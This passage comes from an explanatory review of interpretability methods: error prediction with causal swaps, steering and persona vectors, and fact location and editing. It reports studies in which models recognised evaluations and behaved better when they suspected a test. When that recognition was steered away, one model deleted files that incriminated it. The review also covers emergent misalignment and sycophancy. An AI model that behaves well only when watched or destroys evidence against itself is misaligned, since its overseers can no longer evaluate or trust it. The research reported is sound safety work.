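2. Run the model on the new prompt. Suppose the prompt asks about Cusco and the model answers "Peru".
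3. Copy the values in the subspace from this run into a run on a familiar prompt, such as one about Lyon. If they produced the answer "Peru", they should now change "France" to "Peru".
4. Repeat this with *k* familiar prompts. The score is the number of swaps that give the predicted output, divided by *k*.

If the model answered "Peru" only because the prompt had mentioned Peru earlier, the subspace may not contain Peru, in which case most swaps will fail and the score will be low. A low score suggests that the answer is unreliable. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the predicted tokens instead of counting matches.

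The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers. However, it can miss an error if the variable has a clear but wrong value. For example, if the model represents Cusco as a city in Chile, every swap might give "Chile", and the score would be perfect.

When the variable isn't the answer itself, the high-level model supplies the prediction. In the names task, if the model answered with the first name in the new prompt, the swap should make it give the first name in the familiar prompt. Under the paper's method, researchers can also work out the position from the new prompt instead of from the model's answer. In this task that amounts to knowing the right answer, so a high score from this method would be less impressive.

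### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation is expensive because the model has to generate an answer for every swap. Value probing uses the same subspace but needs no swaps once DAS has found it. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to tell the variable's values apart, such as one country from another. On a new prompt, the score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any value:

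score = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₘ)

If the classifier gives Peru 95%, the subspace seems to hold a clear value. If it gives Peru 40% and Bolivia 35%, the activations lie near the boundary between two values, and the model's answer is more doubtful. Unlike a swap, the classifier doesn't test whether the later layers respond to the value.

### How well the methods predicted errors

The table gives AUC-ROC as a percentage, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

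| Task and inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 98% | 94 | 82 | 80 | 99.9 |
| Names in Chinese | 83% | 77 | 61 | 61 | 99.7 |
| Prices, familiar | 96% | 80 | 96 | 89 | 91 |
| Prices, another currency sign | 91% | 63 | 63 | 78 | 86 |
| Cities, familiar | 90% | 84 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| Cities, another language | 86% | 91 | 81 | 69 | 94 |
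| Multiple choice, familiar | 65% | 81 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Multiple choice, extra option | 55% | 77 | 69 | 77 | 81 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 97% | 68 | 94 | 77 | 92 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 96% | 93 | 83 | 85 | 86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 92% | 74 | 65 | 65 | 77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 unfamiliar sets, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% above that of the earlier baselines. On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe was slightly better on the prices and Harry Potter tasks, but its scores fell much further when the prompts changed. On the names task in story form, the probe scored 44%, which is worse than guessing, and someone who had tested it only on familiar prompts would have had no warning of this.

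Some of the advantage comes from using the causal subspace. An ordinary probe trained there scored 81% for Chinese names, compared with 61% for one trained at the last token. Counterfactual simulation still scored far higher, so the swaps must also have contributed.

The misleading examples in the cities task show how confidence can fail to predict errors. The prompt gave two cities in the same country and then asked about a city in another country. When the examples were from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 93%. When they were from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The best confidence score was only 74%, while counterfactual simulation still reached 93%. The examples apparently led the model to assign high probability to some wrong answers without making the country subspace produce them.

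Confidence did slightly better than the causal methods on familiar multiple-choice questions. These questions cover subjects as different as law and abstract algebra, but the high-level model describes only how the network selects an option, not how it works out the answer. A network that has learned a false fact about law can select the corresponding option in the usual way, so a swap won't reveal the mistake. The extra option reading "The correct answer is A" probably interferes with the selection, which the hypothesis does cover. This may be why counterfactual simulation did better on questions with that option.

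### Why a better swap score doesn't always mean better prediction

Huang and colleagues also compared many subspaces and found that, on familiar inputs, those with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted errors better. This suggests that improving a causal hypothesis usually improves its predictions.

The relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of errors, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Suppose an early subspace holds the city's name. Swapping "Cusco" for "Lyon" there would reliably change the answer from Peru to France. But the model can represent "Cusco" correctly and still give the wrong country, so checking the name won't detect the error.

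A variable that predicts errors therefore has to affect the output and come after the step that fails. When two subspaces have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts errors better. But the choice depends on which errors matter. The subspace for the city's name would be better for detecting typos that make the model misread the name.

### Predicting without a model of the task

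Most questions people ask language models don't come with a ready-made causal hypothesis. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, try to predict errors without one. They use the Jacobian lens to find the token that most often ranks first in the readouts from the last ten layers, then push the activations towards or away from it. They increase the push from 1% to 50% of the activation's length, one percentage point at a time, and stop if the answer changes. An answer that changes after a small push is more likely to be wrong.

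For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average push needed was 13% for right answers and 4% for wrong ones. Across five question sets and three models, however, the AUC-ROC ranged from 56% to 75%. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with Huang and colleagues' results, but a general measure of stability seems to predict errors only modestly well.

A partial hypothesis can also improve an ordinary probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the idea that deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) depend on the kind of character a model is playing. The researchers restricted probes to three directions that separate such characters. This improved most predictions on datasets the probes had not been trained on, but worsened some predictions on the original datasets. The restriction presumably stops a probe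 from learning details peculiar to one dataset.

Li and colleagues' bracket experiment shows that a pattern can help predict a behaviour even if it works against that behaviour. The researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar sequences, distinguish positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. As expected, this made models with one type of these heads follow the nesting rule less, but it made models with the other, more common type follow it more.

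This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables are the more reliable predictors. Huang and colleagues were predicting which answers from one model were wrong, while Li and colleagues were predicting which rule a model had learned. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models trained on the same task, so a head could indicate the rule without implementing it. Developers of a large language model don't have hundreds of similar models from which to learn what a pattern usually means.

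The bracket models also show that ablation results on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component that seems unimportant in the original tests may matter a great deal on new inputs.

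### Predicting the effects of training

Before training a model, some researchers use internal features to predict how training will change it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. They hypothesized that training would strengthen the features that were more active in the better responses. They measured these differences in activity with a sparse autoencoder, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data, and compared the features in its responses before and after training.

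The predictions for the dataset as a whole were good, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the changes). One prediction was that the model would refuse harmful requests less often, which separate safety tests confirmed. The test of the features used prompts from the training data, so the R² doesn't show that the predictions hold for unfamiliar prompts.

Predictions about particular contexts were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, possibly because many of these contexts made up only about 0.1% of the data. One prediction was that the model would flatter users who asked speculative physics questions. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, general tests of sycophancy showed little change after training, but the model did begin to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The internal analysis had found a problem that ordinary tests would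 probably have missed.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict preferences that models pick up from data that never mentions them. They averaged a model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its activations on questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", and counted the answers. The results for Qwen3-14B were uneven:

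| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction for Reagan was far too low and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which a real forecaster could not do. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that the method also requires the forecaster to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

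These methods should be compared with predictions from behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in another, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

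Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions should give them to about 50% of home repair questions. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for a similar experiment on sycophancy.

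This approach needs no internal hypothesis, but it needs a trained model and measurements from earlier ones. The line can also change with the training method. For the step from medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A forecaster who knew only the rate in medicine would have missed this difference. Knowing where training changes a network may therefore improve predictions from behaviour, even when they already work well.

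Another alternative is to ask the model to describe its own behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe when it would refuse a request, and rewarded descriptions that matched its behaviour. A second model using these descriptions then predicted the first model's refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. To improve on this method, a hypothesis about the model's internals would have to predict refusals more accurately, or work where the model's own description can't be trusted.

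### Rare and open-ended behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on sets in which half the answers were wrong, but the errors that matter most are often rare. Suppose 4% of a model's answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only one flagged answer in seven is wrong. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, only about one flagged answer in 2,500 would be. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a detector can have a high score and still be impractical.

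Predictions are also harder when an answer takes many steps. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions, such as ones with different numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were only the organisers' baselines, and neither used a causal hypothesis about how the model solves the problems. Writing such a hypothesis would be much harder than for city names, because each problem may need a different method.

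None of these studies predicted a rare, unprompted action, such as a model deceiving its user partway through a long task. Unlike a mathematics problem, such an action has no right answer to check against. To predict deception with counterfactual simulation, a researcher would need a variable that drives it, enough familiar cases to find that variable, and a rule for what should happen when they transfer its value to another conversation.

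## Using the hypothesis to steer behaviour

Steering requires a much simpler hypothesis than counterfactual simulation does. The researcher supposes that one direction in the activations drives one behaviour, so moving the activations along it should increase the behaviour, and moving them the other way should reduce it. As a high-level model, this hypothesis has one internal variable, the position along the direction, and one rule, that the behaviour increases with that variable. It leaves out what determines the variable and how the variable affects the output.

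Unlike a swap, steering shifts the variable by the same amount on every input. If one direction fully captured the variable, the shift would have a similar effect on every input and change nothing else. In practice, the effect varies and other things change too, but steering can still reveal something about a model or make it behave better.

### Making a steering vector

Most steering vectors are differences of means. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the recipe:

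1. Collect *N* prompts, each with one response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both versions and save the residual stream at layer *ℓ*. Call these activations *a*ᵢ⁺ and *a*ᵢ⁻.
3. Average the differences: *v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻).
4. While the model responds to a new prompt, replace its activation *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it.

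Suppose each activation is two numbers. In one pair, the activation is (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. In another, it is (4, 2) with the behaviour and (2, 0) without it. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 2), so their average, *v*, is (2, 1). Adding α*v* with α = −0.5 changes the activation (3, 2) to (2, 1.5). The second number differed in only one pair, perhaps because of the wording, but steering changes it on every input.

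With α = 1, steering moves the average activation when the behaviour is absent to the average when it is present. If these averages are at −1 and +1 on a line, steering adds 2α to every position, so α = 10 moves an activation from −1 to 19. Such an extreme activation may produce the expected output through computation the network doesn't normally use, as swaps sometimes do.

There is no formula for the best layer and strength, so researchers usually try many combinations. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five strengths from 1 to 10, for a total of 110 runs per behaviour. The best setting raised Gemma-2-9B's share of short-sighted answers from 24% to 98% on multiple-choice questions about whether to take a reward now or a better one later.

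### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to destroy evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses included a comment that the scenario seemed to be a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

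If recognising a test suppresses misaligned actions, subtracting a direction for that recognition should make them more common. Anthropic's researchers tried 14 candidate vectors:

- four sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content";
- six other features, for ideas such as fantasy or living in a simulation;
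- four differences between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

They subtracted each vector at every token position. They chose the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the responses coherent, and excluded any garbled responses from the results. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, although the effect depended on the test:

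| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a motive to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% is the highest result from any vector; most gave 0% to 5%. With only 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so we can't tell whether the steered model really behaved better than Sonnet 4. The difference was much clearer on the sabotage test, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

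The researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never took a misaligned action. This is good evidence that the vectors' content mattered, not just the size of the disturbance. The lengths matched less exactly for the vectors from paired prompts, because those vectors varied in length.

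A version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training reacted more strongly to steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's behaviour improved during training partly because it recognised tests and partly for other reasons.

### What the vectors may have changed

The experiment doesn't establish that the model misbehaved because it no longer recognised the tests. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has shared a company's secrets with students and can delete the incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. Without steering, it refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it by subtracting the difference between a prompt about testing and a prompt about conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing it. Anthropic notes that models rarely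 misbehave in this scenario without first reasoning about it. Steering may have made the model take every available action, or it may have impaired its reasoning.

A vector may also combine two things, such as recognising a test and caring about ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. It is unclear whether the model is restrained by recognising a test or by saying that it has. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, settings in which the model mentioned tests less often tended to produce more worrying behaviour, which is consistent with both explanations.

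Even if the vectors represent the recognition of tests, subtracting them doesn't show how much they affect the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes. So the researchers had the earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of the 100 scenarios. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the natural activity of four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain little of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

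Other evidence does support the hypothesis. The researchers used a different method to find the Jacobian lens directions for words such as "fake", and removing these in the blackmail scenario also made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. Recognising tests therefore probably restrains Sonnet 4.5 in some situations, so the 0% on the original test overstated how well it would behave elsewhere. The 8% does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios are artificial and the result depends on the choice of vector and strength. DeepMind's interpretability team has since cited the case as an example of useful but incomplete understanding.

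### The same method in 2026

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models with better controls. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers used many automatically generated prompts to make three vectors for the concepts of being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. They made the control vectors in the same way, from pairs of prompts that differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a train was arriving at a station or leaving it. They set the steering strength to a tenth of the average length of the model's activations at the middle layer, about the highest strength possible before the outputs became strange.

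According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), subtracting the vectors moderately increased the rate of misaligned behaviour, but it stayed below the rates for unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception and on leaving out important information.

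The Mythos Preview card also gives some reason to question what such vectors represent. When the researchers used a difference-of-means vector for the concept of "being tested" as a probe, its readings agreed only weakly with verbal explanations of the same model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) uses similar vectors as probes instead of for steering, and warns that they may contain unrelated concepts. These probes could distinguish completely invented scenarios from real coding sessions, but could not distinguish scenarios based on real sessions from the real ones.

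Recognising a test may not affect behaviour in a consistent direction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports explanations that natural language autoencoders gave for activations from transcripts flagged by monitoring. In some cases, the model behaved well and the explanations indicated that it believed it was being tested. In others, it complied with the request, although the explanations indicated that it thought the environment was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse. If these explanations are right, changing the belief "this is a test" has no single effect, as with changing total cholesterol.

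### Persona vectors and the effects of training data

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the making of steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. One language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage a trait, and the model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations over the two sets of responses.

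These vectors can indicate what a dataset will do to a model before anyone trains on it. For each prompt in the data, the researchers compare the response in the data with the response the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = mean of (*a*(response in the data) − *a*(model's own response)) · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *a* is the average activation over a response. If the result is large and positive, the data should push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some prompts would produce a high reading whatever the data contained. For example, a request for a villain's speech may do so without teaching the model anything new.

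Chen and colleagues tested their persona vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on various datasets, and the models' shifts along a persona vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in the corresponding trait. Vectors for the other traits gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, which suggests that much of the shift was not specific to one trait.

The vectors can also limit unwanted changes to a model's traits during training. Subtracting a persona vector after training weakens the trait but can make the model less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore added the vector during training and removed it afterwards. Training on data that pushes a model towards a trait normally changes the weights to produce that trait. If the added vector already produces it, training changes the weights less. This limited the shift in the trait and harmed the models' general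 abilities less than subtracting the vector after training.

One effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow form of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans.

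Later that year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. They compared the activity of the autoencoder's features before and after training and found several that seemed to represent kinds of character. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Adding its direction to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from misaligned models made them behave better. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment than either would be alone.

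The feature can also serve as a warning. In some experiments it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. This quick recovery fits the idea that the bad data had mostly strengthened a character the model could already play, but it doesn't prove that one feature was responsible.

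### Where steering fails

An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a vector raises the preference for an answer by one unit on 70% of questions and lowers it by one unit on the other 30%. The average effect is an increase of 0.4 units, but the hypothesis predicts the wrong direction for 30% of the questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which vectors that worked on average often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. Some behaviours in these studies hardly responded to steering at all.

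It is hard to predict which inputs will respond to steering. Hundia and colleagues tried to do so from where an input's activation lies between the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it. This position helped with multiple-choice questions on which the two groups of activations were well separated. When the models wrote full responses, its usefulness varied with the behaviour, the model and the tokens used to make the steering vector.

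Side effects limit how strongly a model can be steered. At high strengths the model's text deteriorates, so Anthropic's researchers had to keep the strength low, but weaker steering may not change the behaviour. A steering vector can also have its intended effect and still do harm, as when Basu and colleagues' steered medical model began to miss hazards it had previously caught.

Steering also has to be judged against simply asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into their answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores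 0 overall.

Prompting scored about 0.89 on average, compared with 0.24 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.17 for sparse autoencoder features. Yet difference-of-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so, as with probes, a direction that tracks a concept well may be a poor way to control it.

For many purposes, then, a prompt is the better tool. But a prompt would not have worked well for Sonnet 4.5, because telling a model that it is not being tested brings up tests. Prompting also doesn't test a hypothesis about the model's internals. If we ask a model to be more cautious and it is, we don't learn which internal variable caused the change.

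### Agreement among the training differences

If a behaviour corresponds to one direction, the pairs used to make the vector should differ in about the same way. Braun tested this on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI's behaviour and personality. He measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Steering tended to be more reliable when the similarity was higher.

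Suppose two pairs have the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the second difference is (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3), which is a third as long and has a similarity of only 0.32 with each. This second average doesn't describe either pair well, so there is little reason to expect it to work on a new input.

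A related measure, the discriminability index *d*′, shows how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector. It is the distance between their averages divided by their typical spread. On the scale where the averages are −1 and +1, a spread of 0.5 gives a *d*′ of 4. If each group follows a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort 98% of the examples correctly. A spread of 2 gives a *d*′ of 1, and the same cut-off would sort only 69% correctly.

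Hundia and colleagues used *d*′ to choose the layer. For multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest *d*′ typically achieved 83% of the best possible improvement, and trying the top three layers achieved 97%. For full responses, the top three typically achieved 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the researchers used to make the vector. Trying only three layers reduces the number of runs from 110 to 15, although it doesn't guarantee success. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the recommended layers lowered the score from 86% to 82%.

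High agreement and good separation suggest that one direction summarises the behaviour adequately, but other directions may too. Braun made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. So a successful steering vector is one way to change a behaviour, but the model may not normally use that exact direction.

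### Linear accessibility

Even if a direction separates examples well, later layers may not respond to it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained an ordinary classifier that identified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Hundia and colleagues avoided this problem by starting at layer 10.

Billa instead uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this ranks the right answer first among all tokens. Measuring it requires no training or steering.

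The main test used 24 families of questions, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each family, Billa compared the highest linear accessibility at any layer with the largest increase in an answer's probability from steering. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 77 percentage points. For families with accessibility below 5%, such as whether a number is odd or even, the increase was typically less than one percentage point.

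The explanation is that the model's output step is roughly linear. If *C* is that step and *d* is the vector we add, then

*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*)

So steering raises the probability of "Asia" if *C*(*d*) gives "Asia" a high score. This is usually the case when *d* is the difference between the two values of a concept that the logit lens can read.

This also explains why the layer matters. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the accessibility of Billa's factual concepts was zero up to layer 15. A vector from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". For four of five types of task, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility worked almost as well as steering at the best layer. For the fifth, geography, it had only 0.1% of the best effect, because that layer was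 three layers after the best one.

Some of the high correlation comes from families that are easy to predict because both numbers are close to zero. Among families with an accessibility above 10%, the correlation was still at least 0.84 on three of the models, but only about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. One of the exceptions was a family about gender, which had an accessibility of 50%, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 1.2 points. Billa attributes the small increase to the word's starting probability of about 40%, but that left plenty of room for a larger one.

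Billa distinguishes three situations. If even a flexible, non-linear classifier can't recover the answer from a layer, the concept isn't there yet and no steering at that layer will work. If the classifier succeeds but the logit lens fails, the layer contains the information, but in a form that difference-of-means steering can't use. If the logit lens succeeds, steering along one direction should be enough.

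Billa takes the middle case to mean that the model stores the concept non-linearly, but a low accessibility may mean only that the researcher has looked for the wrong direction. In the Jacobian lens experiments, swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the middle layers changed Claude's answers, although those directions differ from the ones the output matrix uses. This suggests that a concept can have a usable direction that the logit lens misses.

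High accessibility is also ambiguous. In the last layers, adding a vector that the output matrix maps to "Paris" is close to adding "Paris" to the answer. Success there confirms that the direction affects the output, but not that the model used it to compute anything. The measure also requires a known, single-token answer, so it can't yet assess hypotheses that a single direction underlies sycophancy, a toxic persona or a model's recognition that it is being tested.

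## Why knowing where a fact is recalled does not show where to edit it

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers can also change the weights, for example to correct an outdated fact. In 2023, researchers found that the result of a causal experiment for locating a particular fact in a model gave almost no indication of which layer to edit. Another group had run the experiment in 2022, and it appeared to show where the model keeps a fact. Editing the weights there seemed sensible, and the experiment led to a successful editing method.

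### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a language model recalls a fact. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
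3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one token and one layer. Let the model compute everything that follows from it.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3. The difference is the tracing effect.
5. Do the same for every other token and layer.

If the noise lowers the probability from 90% to 0% and restoring one activation raises it to 45%, restoring that activation has recovered half of the loss. The procedure is a swap with the clean sentence as the source and the noisy one as the base.

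Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. They hypothesized that these MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

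### Editing a fact with ROME

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in one MLP. This matrix, *W*, turns the activations of the MLP's neurons into its output. ROME treats the activations as a key and the output as the value that the key retrieves. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neurons' activations at the last token. This is the key, *k*.
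2. Use gradient descent to find an output, *v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its continuations of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Replace *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on other facts.

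The method worked well by the standards of the time. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every original prompt and for 96% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was more probable 75% of the time, down from 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40%.

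"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at different tokens and layers. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. The paper took this as evidence of understanding where and how the model stores facts, but the comparison used averages over many facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

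Editing a fact can work even at a layer far from where tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could recall. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model. Many of the traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 still worked.

The researchers edited each fact at several layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

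Those two figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME's scores varied too little for tracing to explain much. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was between that layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also used three other editing methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning either one layer or five. They applied all four methods to five editing problems, in case inserting a false fact doesn't depend on where the true one is. The table uses their example of a university in Madrid and gives the largest improvement from any method.

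| Editing problem | Aim | Extra variance explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave in the noisy run | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

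Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which usually left plenty for tracing to explain. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it resembles tracing most closely because both use the same noisy input and target. Even for fact forcing, editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Explanations that failed

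One possible explanation was that models spread each fact over so many layers that any edit reaches part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces. For ROME, tracing still added only 0.2 points.

Another possible explanation was a mismatch in scale. Restoring one MLP has little effect, so tracing usually restores several adjacent layers at once, whereas ROME edits one. But editing the same five layers that the trace had restored didn't make tracing a better guide to where to edit, and neither did widening the trace to ten layers.

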